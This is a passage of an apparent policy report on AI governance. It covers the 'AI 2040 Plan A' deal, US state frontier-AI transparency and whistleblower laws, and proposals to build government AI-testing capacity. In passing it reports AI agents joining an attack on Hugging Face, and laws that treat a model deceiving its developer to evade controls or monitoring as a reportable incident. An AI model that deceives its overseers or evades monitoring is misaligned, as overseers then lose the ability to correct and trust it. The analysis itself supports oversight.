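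The political objection is harder to answer. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that inspections can't settle who keeps the technological lead. Plan A attracts China by giving its companies access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions the US is least likely to make. China would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. Alexander replies that an enforced tie would be in China's interest because it is losing the race, but that doesn't explain why the US would sign.

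*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that the agreement has no decision procedures. The authors' answer is research transparency, which *Total research transparency would be nice* describes as the heart of the plan. Each side would see all the research and object to what it doesn't like, and perhaps the two would agree to ban it. But two governments that see the same dangerous experiment can still disagree about what to do, and they would have to decide together every time they raised the capability limit.

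Mowshowitz replies to people who call the politics impossible that extended lockdowns and trillions in cash payments also looked impossible in January 2020. The comparison is fair but limited, because the pandemic measures were national and no government had to trust a rival to carry them out. Kokotajlo doesn't claim that anyone will listen, but he told Axios that it is "still good to recommend what would actually be good".

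Even sympathetic readers find the economics hard to believe. The citizen's dividend starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, and *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the middle of the decade. Richard Ngo, who criticised drafts for the authors, doubts that AI would spread through the economy so quickly. Mowshowitz also finds the numbers too optimistic, but thinks the plan would survive much slower growth. He is probably right about the inspections and the capability limit. But the authors rely on visible benefits like the dividend to keep the public and both governments committed to the deal, so it would have less support if growth were ordinary.

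### If superintelligence were due in 2036

The authors built Plan A for a world in which unrestricted progress would produce superintelligence in 2030. If it would instead take until 2036 and the two countries still signed the deal in 2029, they would be signing it seven years ahead rather than one. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* calls it regrettable that the authors say little about slower progress, and readers of Astral Codex Ten asked how the plan would adapt.

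All the measures on chips and research would take effect immediately. Countries would have to find the chips, move them, pay for inspectors and build data centres abroad, and companies would have to give up their trade secrets. These measures would be in force for seven years before the danger arrived, instead of one. The 2029 halt to training would have the worst trade-off, because it would stop models that were still years away from automating AI research, and the public would lose whatever those models could have done.

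The capability limit, by contrast, would hardly matter until the end. In the authors' default trajectory, only two months separate AI that matches top experts from superintelligence. With an equally fast finish, unrestricted AI wouldn't reach the mid-2030s limit until about the end of 2035. With a slower finish, the limit would start to constrain AI somewhat earlier. Until then, the guarded data centres meant for genius-level AI would stand empty. There would also be no boom to fund the dividend, so a government that started paying it in 2033 as planned would have to use ordinary taxes.

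With the later date, the countries would also gain only four years instead of ten if they still aimed for 2040, with about the same effort. To gain the full ten years, they would have to keep the deal in place until 2046, which is seventeen years instead of eleven. Slower progress would also hold back a hidden project, making the missing 1.5% of chips a less urgent problem, but it wouldn't help the two governments stay on good terms.

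In Plan A's story, politicians act because a series of alarming AI incidents has frightened them, so slower AI progress might also delay the deal. This only partly protects the plan against starting too early, because AI can frighten politicians long before it is close to superintelligence, as Claude Mythos Preview did in 2026 with its hacking ability alone.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, says he doesn't know whether superintelligence is close or AI will remain an ordinary technology. He suggests that both camps agree in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25% or an extreme pandemic, and become much more open to a slowdown if enough of them appear. Sceptics could agree to this because they expect the signs never to appear. Mowshowitz likes the idea but asks who would make the agreement and why anyone would honour it, given how many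 supposed red lines people have already crossed. He also concedes that Plan A would be "a very large mistake" if superintelligence weren't coming before 2050.

If AGI arrives in the 2030s, the most sensible version of the plan would probably begin its preparations before its restrictions. Governments could register chips and develop monitoring equipment in the 2020s, much as Marsh proposed, and halt training only after a trigger had been met.

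### Did the forecasts change the advice?

Less than a month after Plan A came out, AI Futures Project published tentative proposals for US-only regulation. On 30 September, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee about AI agents that act beyond human control. In his opening statement (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*), he guessed there was a 50% chance that companies would automate AI research and development by the end of 2028. He reminded the senators that about a thousand AI agents had taken part in the summer's attack on the software platform Hugging Face, and warned that automated research would involve swarms hundreds of times larger.

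The senators split over whether slowing AI would hand China the lead, according to Liu (2026), *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. Krishnan (2026), *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that the chairman, Josh Hawley, wanted companies to pay for the damage their systems cause, and that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. Five days later, Kokotajlo asked the New York City Council for more transparency and slower development of frontier AI, according to dpa-AFX (2026), *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing*.

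At every stage, the team and its guest wanted outsiders to see what the companies are doing, wanted an accurate account of where the chips are, and preferred a deal with China to a race. Plan A added the capability limit, compulsory openness about research, the dividend and the threat to destroy computers. The team, which had earlier refused to recommend anything, began making recommendations. Marsh's joint committee no longer featured, and joint control of the chip supply replaced export controls aimed at China.

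The order of events suggests that the authors did not turn to a ten-year plan because they had come to expect a longer wait for AGI. Marsh was already describing a ten-year takeoff in 2025. The team released Plan A in July 2026, three months after its forecasts had moved earlier again. It had spent most of its time on the project "for the past year", so the work began when Kokotajlo's median was still somewhere between 2028 and the end of 2029. Longer forecasts would also be an odd reason to propose something so much more drastic.

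The authors explain the change differently. Kokotajlo told Axios that delaying superintelligence "gives society more time to prepare", and Larsen said that the world was "currently on track for this really scary status quo". Even in January 2026, when its median forecasts were at their latest, AI Futures Project insisted that AGI might be built soon and that people should prepare for it. In announcing Plan A, the team described its shift simply as having "tried out both forecasting and planning".

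The later dates may still have helped by leaving time for a deal, though the announcement doesn't mention this. In April 2025, Kokotajlo put even odds on AGI by 2028, so a deal signed in 2029 would have come too late on the timeline he expected. His later forecasts left just enough time for an election, a negotiation and a year or two of work on monitoring equipment.

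## Transparency laws and whistleblower protection

Plan A would force frontier developers to publish most of their research. The transparency laws that three American states adopted in 2025 and 2026 require only a safety plan, a report with each new model, and prompt notice to officials when something goes badly wrong. The costs are low enough to make it plausible that these laws are no-regret measures, as people often call them, but several of the benefits are smaller than they first appear.

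### What developers must disclose

California's legislature first tried to regulate frontier models with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. He then convened an expert group, whose June 2025 report recommended more openness, incident reporting and stronger protection for whistleblowers. Much of that became law in September 2025 with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53.

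SB 53 has two tiers of requirements. Every company that uses more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model must publish a short report when it releases the model, and must tell the state about "critical safety incidents". Companies that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, which explains how they test for catastrophic risks, respond to the risks they find, protect model weights and use outside experts.

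"Catastrophic risk" here means only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

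New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December but complained that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". The legislature then aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, is still stricter than California's in requiring companies to describe their safety practices "in detail" and to report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) singles out for its independent audits.

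The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary. It gives companies a recognised way to meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act, and the Commission has been able to fine companies that breach those duties since August 2026. The table shows what each set of rules requires of the largest developers.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
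|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Framework, and a report with each model | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to manage risk |
| Sent to officials | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Same | Same | Full framework and model reports |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
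| Outside checks | Must disclose whether there were any | Same | Yearly audit from 2028 | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $3 million | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (AI Act) |

The American public will see less than the table suggests. Developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security if released. Incident reports are exempt from public-records law in all three states. California officials may pass them to the legislature, but the state's yearly report on incidents will contain only anonymised totals.

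### What the laws cost each year

The best official figures are for the state's own costs. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) reports that the state's Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year afterwards, on eight staff and some consultants. The estimate seems to date from an earlier draft of the bill, in which the department received the incident reports. The Office of Emergency Services now receives them, but the work is much the same. New York will charge its costs to the large developers. If its office also cost $2 million a year and five companies split the bill equally, each would pay $400,000 a year.

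The companies' costs are harder to estimate. The bill's sponsors told the legislature that its demands were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". Sponsors have an incentive to play down the burden, but the California Legislature also found that publishing such frameworks had become standard practice among the major developers. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly backed the Illinois bill, including its audits, according to *Illinois Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill Requiring Audits of AI Companies*. Their support suggests they can afford to comply, although large companies sometimes welcome rules that are harder on their smaller rivals.

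A rough calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose ten large developers each spend an extra $1 million a year because of these laws, and each of the three states spends $2 million. The yearly cost, c, is then $16 million. If each developer spends $10 million instead, c is $106 million. Without counting any benefit from AGI, the laws pay for themselves if they reduce the yearly chance of a disaster by at least:

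p = c / L

where L is the damage the disaster would do.

| Extra cost per developer | Total per year | Total over 15 years | Reduction needed for a $1 billion disaster | Reduction needed for a $100 billion disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $16 million | $240 million | 1.6 percentage points a year | 0.016 points |
| $10 million | $106 million | $1.59 billion | 10.6 points a year | 0.106 points |

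At the higher cost, a disclosure law could not realistically be expected to pay for itself by preventing the smallest disasters that the definition covers. It would have to help with much larger ones or bring other benefits. The lower cost is probably closer to the truth, because the companies were already doing most of the work. It would be 0.2% of revenue for a company that only just counts as large. Even so, it is a reasonable guess, not an established fact, that these laws are "no-regret" in the strict sense of being worth the money even if AGI never comes.

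### Benefits that don't depend on AGI

AI could help someone make a biological weapon before it matches people at everything, and the frameworks have to address that danger now. The ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk is also useful no matter when AGI arrives, because it gives investors, customers and officials some reason to believe what a company tells them about its safety work.

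The laws do less about cybercrime and fraud. The definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks and "theft by false pretense", but only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight and the incident is enormous. It doesn't cover a criminal who directs an AI model to break into banks, or an ordinary scam that uses a cloned voice. But under the EU Code, companies must report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days, whether or not the damage reaches a billion dollars.

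Incident reporting has a similar limit. Companies must report the theft of model weights or the loss of control of a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. They must also report harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes. The main incident they must report even without injury is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An attack like the one on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 would probably have to fit that category to be reportable. California's legislators addressed opponents' concerns partly by limiting some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually do harm, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

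Reporting near misses as well as disasters matters more if AGI is a long way off. Regulators would learn a great deal about how AI systems fail from a decade of near-miss reports, as aviation authorities do from near collisions. If only disasters were reported, regulators might have almost nothing to learn from.

Other provisions depend much more on AGI, or at least on AI that can do a large share of AI research. Large developers must regularly send officials summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. The early signs of a takeoff would appear in that internal use. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a more direct approach in which each developer would send the federal government confidential quarterly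 reports on how far it has automated its research, and report important changes within four business days. If AGI is twenty years away, officials would read many uneventful reports first, but the reports would cost little and give officials a baseline for recognising an unusual quarter.

### Paperwork, and frameworks that go stale

A company can comply with these requirements and still be unsafe. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that SB 53 prescribes no particular standards, so a developer only has to explain whether it manages catastrophic risk and, if so, how. ARI objects that letting companies define safety on their own terms amounts to having no standards.

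A company faces a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking a promise in its framework but none for leaving the promise out, so cautious lawyers will prefer vague frameworks. New York's demand for detail should make vagueness a little harder. A company can also remove a commitment that becomes inconvenient, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

Supporters can fairly reply that disclosure was never meant to make models safe by itself. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the main task of frontier regulation, at least for now, is to reduce uncertainty and disagreement about the risks. Published frameworks help with that. Anyone can see when a company weakens a commitment, and lawmakers who later want binding standards can start from what the companies already claim to do. The second benefit takes years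 to appear, so it is larger if AGI arrives later.

However, the laws require a developer that redacts a document to keep the full version for only five years. If AGI arrives in 2038, an investigator who wants to know what companies redacted from their 2028 frameworks may find that the originals no longer exist. A longer retention period would cost almost nothing.

Frameworks can also fall behind the technology, so all three states require large developers to review theirs at least once a year. California's Department of Technology must also recommend each year whether to change the definitions of who is covered, but only the legislature can change them. Legislators dropped an earlier plan to let the attorney general adjust the definition by regulation. The department's review does not cover the three routes to catastrophe, so the law could miss a kind of danger that nobody was worried about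 in 2025.

New York has more room to adapt. Its new office must recommend updates to the law, and the Department of Financial Services can write its own rules. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that these may include new reporting or publication requirements. That flexibility is valuable over fifteen years, but it also lets the yearly cost grow without another vote.

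ARI would have a federal regulator set minimum standards and revise them on a fixed cycle. The regulator could add new kinds of risk but not remove the ones in the statute, and safety margins could never fall below those of the previous cycle. These rules would stop companies from quietly lowering their standards. Over a long wait for AGI, they could also leave developers testing for dangers that had turned out to be minor, so it matters that Congress would have to renew the whole scheme after nine years.

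### Small companies

Critics of SB 1047 complained that as computing gets cheaper, a cut-off based on training computation would eventually cover far more than frontier models, and Ball and Ramakrishnan agree. If prices fell by 30% a year, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $3 million after ten years. Regulators would then devote attention to companies nowhere near the frontier. The cut-off can also miss dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that did better than many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the cut-off.

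The revenue test in the state laws eases the problem for small companies, and the duties that remain should not deter a serious one. A start-up that trained a model using 10²⁶ operations in 2036 would have to publish its web address and contact details, along with the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses and any restrictions on them. Most of this belongs on an ordinary product page. The start-up would also have to report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, in California, tell its safety staff about their rights.

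Big companies outside the AI business could have more reason to complain, because the $500 million test counts all the revenue of a company and its affiliates, whatever the source. If a supermarket chain trained its own model in the 2030s on what had become a modest amount of computing, it would need a full catastrophic-risk framework. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a better test, such as a company's annual spending on AI research and development. ARI's version would cover only developers that have trained a 10²⁶ model and spent at least $100 million on training within the past year.

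### Independent audits

Audits cost more than disclosure because someone outside the company has to do the checking. SB 53 once required audits starting in 2030, and New York's bill also required them, but legislators removed both requirements, while Illinois kept its own. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires auditors to check each year whether a large developer has substantially complied with its disclosure duties, and to assess its internal controls. Auditors may see unredacted documents. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, later amendments clarified the auditors' qualifications and the protection of company secrets after Anthropic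 and others raised concerns.

These audits mainly check compliance. An auditor can find that a company has followed its framework without judging whether the framework is any good. ARI calls the latter "adequacy" and thinks only the government should judge it.

There is also a shortage of auditors. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that there is roughly a year and a half to build the expertise, and ARI sees no healthy market for independent verification yet. If AGI arrived at the end of 2028, each company might have had only one audit, by inexperienced auditors. By 2040, each would have had about a dozen, and the auditors would have become much better at the job. But the companies would have been choosing and paying their auditors all that time, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. ARI proposes that the government do all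 the examining at first. If a good market developed, each company would eventually face two private examiners for each kind of risk, one it had chosen and one the government had assigned.

So unlike disclosure, audits are not cheap at any date. If each developer's yearly audit cost $2 million, auditing ten developers would cost $20 million a year, more than the lower estimate above for the whole yearly cost of disclosure. The best argument for starting early is that auditors need years of practice before anyone relies on them, which supports starting with modest audits and making them more demanding as models become more dangerous.

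### Whom whistleblower laws protect

Officials also depend on employees to tell them what a company leaves out of its reports. SB 53 bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing a *covered employee* who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the transparency rules. The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate, but the law doesn't list journalists.

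Covered employees have strong protection. An employee who sues has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. Courts can intervene before the case ends, and employees who win can recover their legal fees. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give the person who reported a problem monthly updates, and share reports with directors every quarter, except with any director the report accuses.

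Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents are covered. An engineer who discovers a problem during other work may not be covered. Legislators cut contractors from the bill, so they have no protection under it.

Ordinary Californian law protects all employees who report illegal acts, but as Newsom's expert group pointed out, a company can take a clear risk and violate its own policies without breaking any law. SB 53 protects covered employees who report a catastrophic danger even if no law has been broken. It also gives other employees some protection, because a large developer now breaks the law when it disregards its own framework, and any employee who reports that is reporting an illegal act. This protection covers more when the framework is more specific, but most staff are still unprotected if they report a danger that the framework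 doesn't mention.

New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions. Illinois's law protects employees and requires an anonymous reporting channel. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents this channel as an advance on California, but California's SB 53 already requires one with the same monthly and quarterly updates.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with bipartisan support in May 2025, would fill much of the gap. It would protect current and former employees and contractors, whatever their job, who report a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company had broken no law. They wouldn't have to show that more than 50 people were at risk. They could complain to the Department of Labor and go to court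 if the department took too long, and companies couldn't make them sign these rights away.

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It covers contractors, trainees and former staff as well as employees, and in some circumstances it protects people who go public, but it is unlikely to be much help to a researcher in San Francisco. In principle it is limited to breaches of EU law. But the AI Act obliges companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most capable models, so a company that ignores a grave danger is probably breaching the Act.

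### What whistleblowing costs

Whistleblower protection costs little when nobody uses it. California's Senate analysts could not predict the number of complaints, but they estimated that a courtroom costs about $1,000 an hour to run. A few long cases a year would cost very little compared with the law's other expenses.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, has a longer record of rewarding whistleblowers. Congress created its whistleblower programme in 2010, after the financial crisis. In the 2012 fiscal year, the first full one, the SEC received 3,001 tips and paid its first award, of about $50,000. In 2024 it received 24,980 tips and paid about $255 million to 47 people. The awards come from penalties that wrongdoers pay, not from taxpayers.

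The comparison is imperfect because the SEC pays informants between 10% and 30% of what it collects in large cases, while neither SB 53 nor the federal AI bill offers any reward. The growth in tips also exaggerates how much the programme was used, because two people sent in more than 14,000 of the 2024 total. Even without those two, the SEC received more than three times as many tips as in 2012. Employees need time to learn that a channel exists and to see that others have used it safely. A government that waited until AGI looked close before protecting whistleblowers would need employees to trust a new channel right away.

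### Provisions to keep and provisions to review

Whistleblower protection is the policy most likely to be worth having no matter when AGI arrives. Incident reporting, the ban on misleading statements and the basic model report also impose a small enough burden to be worth keeping whether AGI comes in 2028 or 2045. Extending whistleblower protection to more employees and incident reporting to more near misses would improve both with little added burden.

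SB 53's dollar amounts need regular review because the law doesn't adjust them for inflation. At 3% a year, by 2040 the $500 million revenue test would be worth about $320 million in 2025 dollars, and the $1 million maximum fine about $640,000. The law would gradually cover smaller companies and punish large ones less. The computing cut-off and the list of catastrophic dangers will need updating for technical reasons, and California's yearly recommendations help only if legislators act on them. Audits deserve the closest review. After the first three or four rounds, Illinois will know what they cost and whether they found anything missing from the companies' own reports.

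## Building government expertise before it is needed

Under transparency laws, officials will regularly receive reports from AI companies, but somebody in government has to understand them. Christoph Winter, who directs the Institute for Law & AI, and his colleague Charlie Bullock think governments should acquire that expertise now, almost regardless of cost, and postpone most of the rules that the expertise might later support. They call this strategy "radical optionality".

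### Four premises

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) starts from a real possibility of *transformative AI* within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Because this definition concerns effects rather than abilities, AGI could exist for some years before it counted as transformative. The premise is easy to accept, since even the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, whose median date for AGI was late, implied about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. When Bullock (2026) restated the argument in July, he extended the period to about 15 years and left the rest unchanged.

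Winter and Bullock's second premise is that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to handle them. They think governments have a terrible record of guessing. In 1992, for example, the US Congress passed a law to regulate home taping, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost immediately. Winter and Bullock conclude that detailed rules should wait.

The third premise is that governments will eventually have to oversee the technology. Transformative AI might matter as much militarily as nuclear weapons, which hardly anyone would let private citizens buy freely. If officials are unprepared when they step in, they may regulate too harshly, or burden companies without protecting anyone.

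The last premise is that institutions take years to build. Governments have to recruit scarce experts, set up secure ways to test models and write suitable legal powers. If they could do this quickly, they could wait until the danger was clear. The think tank IFP (the Institute for Progress) describes the US government's response when Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, after more than a year of warnings that AI was nearing that model's level of hacking ability. The White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an improvised meeting. Weeks later, the agency that defends critical infrastructure against cyberattacks still didn't have access to the model.

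In a web preview of the essay, Winter and Bullock list another premise, that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks. The case for regulating lightly in the meantime depends on this premise, but the case for preparing does not, because pessimists also have reason to want competent officials.

They conclude from these premises that governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on readiness while placing only negligible burdens on AI companies.

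### What the money would buy

Much of the money would go to public bodies that test AI models. The US government founded its own in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and later renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. CAISI's work includes testing whether a model gives real help to someone making a biological weapon and whether foreign models contain backdoors. The British equivalent is the AI Security Institute.

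CAISI received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, as it had in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP puts CAISI's funding at about $15 million by adding half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. The British institute's budget is around $80 million, about eight times CAISI's $10 million, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Winter and Bullock put the ratio at roughly ten to one.

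IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overhead. At that rate, $10 million would pay for at most 28 people, with almost nothing left for the computing that tests require.

IFP also estimated that a limited version of CAISI, which could run basic tests and write basic standards, would cost $26 million a year. A version equipped for everything the Trump administration has asked of it would cost $84 million, about the price of one F-35 fighter. The larger budget includes $24.6 million for developing tests and standards and $13.7 million for running the tests and following the field. If all of the $52 million for CAISI's four main lines of work were spent on technical staff, it would pay for about 150 people.

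Politicians have been moving slowly towards these figures. The White House requested $27 million for the 2027 fiscal year. A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte would give CAISI a permanent legal basis and $20 million a year, although he told a hearing in July that it would probably need closer to $100 million. The spending bill that covers the department, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), was still a draft on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year.

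The rest of the programme is mostly cheaper. Winter and Bullock want secure channels through which agencies and allied governments can share what they learn about models, as the British institute already does with CAISI. They also want auditors who can check companies' safety plans, and voluntary security standards that companies would have to meet to win federal contracts. A "reserve corps" of private-sector experts could advise the government in an emergency. Agencies would agree in advance how to share sensitive information in a crisis, and practise by using these arrangements in ordinary times.

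Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out wider emergency powers. Such powers might be useful in a real crisis, but they think the US government has already abused its existing ones to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation.

### A 95% chance of waste

Winter and Bullock argue that a policy is worth paying for even if there is a 95% chance that it wastes the money, because the remaining 5% concerns perhaps the most important invention in history. The calculation behind this is simple. If spending C has a probability q of helping, it breaks even when the benefit in the successful case is:

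B = C / q

With q at 5%, the benefit has to be at least twenty times the cost. The table applies this threshold to four budgets, without discounting later years.

| Annual budget | Cost over 3 years | Cost over 15 years | Benefit needed after 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million (CAISI in 2026) | $30 million | $150 million | $3 billion |
| $26 million (IFP's limited version) | $78 million | $390 million | $7.8 billion |
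| $84 million (IFP's equipped version) | $252 million | $1.26 billion | $25.2 billion |
| $850 million (the UK's share of government spending, applied to the US) | $2.55 billion | $12.75 billion | $255 billion |

American output is roughly $30 trillion a year, so $25.2 billion is less than 0.1% of it. Better officials could save that much by preventing one moderately large disaster. The equipped version costs five times as much over a fifteen-year wait as over a three-year one, but it still looks like a reasonable bet.

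The argument is weaker as a case for "almost unlimited" spending. Winter and Bullock assume a 5% chance of some positive impact, then weigh the cost against the importance of the whole invention. But a policy can have some effect on an enormous event and still be worth very little. They say the costs would be justified "a thousand times over", which at a 5% chance would require a benefit 20,000 times the cost. To justify fifteen years of spending on the equipped CAISI by that margin, its 150 testers would have to produce a benefit of about $25 trillion, which is a lot to expect.

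The same reasoning would also justify almost unlimited spending to guard against engineered pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes and anything else that might devastate civilisation. A government could afford twenty programmes at $84 million a year each (about $1.7 billion in total), or even at $850 million each ($17 billion). But it couldn't give them all unlimited money, and it would soon run out of experts, since testing AI models and preparing for pandemics require some of the same biologists. It therefore has to compare what the next million dollars would achieve in each programme. CAISI does well by that standard because it is so small, but its advantage would shrink as it grew.

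Winter and Bullock reject a similar argument when others use it to support strict regulation. Some scholars say that even a tiny chance of AI killing everyone outweighs any ordinary benefit. Winter and Bullock reply that the potential benefits may be just as vast, and that restrictions might not reduce the danger. They would presumably say that wasted money does less harm than lost innovation. That is plainly true for tens of millions of dollars, but it gets harder to defend as spending rises.

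### If progress stalls

Winter and Bullock concede that their measures would be "mostly redundant" if AI progress levelled off and transformative systems were clearly not coming. But AGI could arrive late without progress levelling off. It could come in 2041 after fifteen years of steady progress, with new dangers to test for in most of those years. A plateau might also be hard to distinguish from a pause between advances, and a government without its own experts would have to rely on AI companies to tell it which was happening.

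They may even concede too much. If progress had stopped in the autumn of 2026, somebody would still have needed to test new versions of existing models for hacking ability and help banks and power companies with their defences. Governments could have cut the work aimed at much more powerful AI, such as the reserve corps and most of the long-range research. Testing is therefore closer to a no-regret measure than the reserve corps is.

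### Fifteen years of readiness

A longer wait gives officials time to learn. Testers who have examined ten generations of models know what an ordinary improvement looks like and have had time to learn which of their early tests were useless. But governments build this expertise only if enough testers stay. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the July hearing that experts can easily earn more in the private sector, so he wants an organisation that can recruit them for "tours of duty". Bullock mentions ten-figure pay offers from Meta.

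Short tours of duty work well if AGI arrives soon, because they bring in people who know the latest models, but they work less well over fifteen years. If everyone stays for two years and arrivals are evenly spread, the average employee has about one year's experience at the agency in both 2029 and 2041. If only a tenth of the staff leave each year, average experience at an agency that begins with new recruits rises to about two and a half years after three years and nearly eight after fifteen. So the later AGI is likely to arrive, the more a testing body needs a core of permanent staff in addition to short-term experts.

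Tests also go out of date, so a government should expect to pay for them several times over fifteen years. IFP says CAISI's tests, once built, can run for many years without major updates, which would let CAISI hire most of its engineers early and move them to other work later. That seems optimistic. AI has already improved faster than experts forecast on at least one hard programming benchmark, and officials can't use a test that every model passes to tell which is more dangerous. The systems being tested also change. The researcher Sayash Kapoor told Associated Press that older methods check only an AI agent's final result, such as whether it booked the right flight, and can miss a huge mistake along the way.

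Agencies can also lose their purpose quickly, as CAISI's troubles in 2026 show. It got a new director in April who was gone within days, and the replacement resigned after a few months. It also stopped publishing its research on how safely AI systems performed. Senator Ted Budd complained about this to two White House officials in June, according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). The halt may not have been total, since NIST's page for the centre lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released that month.

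By October the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. That month, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. Some people told Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Others feared that officials would soften its findings to please the industry. An agency that must last until 2041 will go through four presidential elections, so it will probably face such pressure more than once.

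An agency's funding tends to shrink even when nobody attacks it. After the terrorist and anthrax attacks of 2001, Congress greatly increased its grants to help states prepare for health emergencies. The main grant programme, run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, received roughly $940 million in 2002. By 2020 it received about $675 million, or about half its 2002 value after inflation. A companion programme for hospitals fell from about $515 million in 2004 to about $275 million. In March 2020, Congress passed its first emergency package for COVID-19, worth about $8.3 billion. It is hard to say how much better the country would have coped if the grants had kept their value, but health departments might have spent the preceding years training people, and the emergency money came too late for that.

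Obernolte's bill would protect CAISI from abolition by executive order, but it wouldn't stop Congress from letting the budget shrink. The safest protection is probably regular work that other people depend on. Banks and power companies that use CAISI's findings every month would notice if the findings stopped coming, whereas few people would notice the decline of a unit that existed only for a future emergency.

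### Objections from both sides

Winter and Bullock argue that people who want strict rules now, such as a ban on some AI research or a licence for every powerful model, should also support preparing to regulate while they campaign for more. These people think that preparation is too little. Winter and Bullock answer that research would continue in authoritarian countries, and that a treaty against frontier AI had no realistic chance of becoming law soon.

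That is good advice, but testers also need legal authority. Without it, they can't examine a model if the company refuses to hand it over, and they can't stop its release if they find something alarming. Passing a law to give them these powers could take as long as recruiting them, which is a reason to write some powers into law early, with conditions on when officials may use them. Winter and Bullock mention such conditional rules favourably. A reader of Bullock's article pointed out that deciding when to use the powers is the harder problem.

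Opponents of any new regulation worry, conversely, that officials who gain the ability to regulate AI will look for reasons to use it. They point to nuclear power, where strict rules may have held back a clean source of energy and caused many deaths from air pollution. Winter and Bullock take this worry seriously, but reply that testing models and hiring experts aren't coercive powers, and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies. Bullock adds that if the public suddenly demands regulation, companies will be better off with officials who know how to write it.

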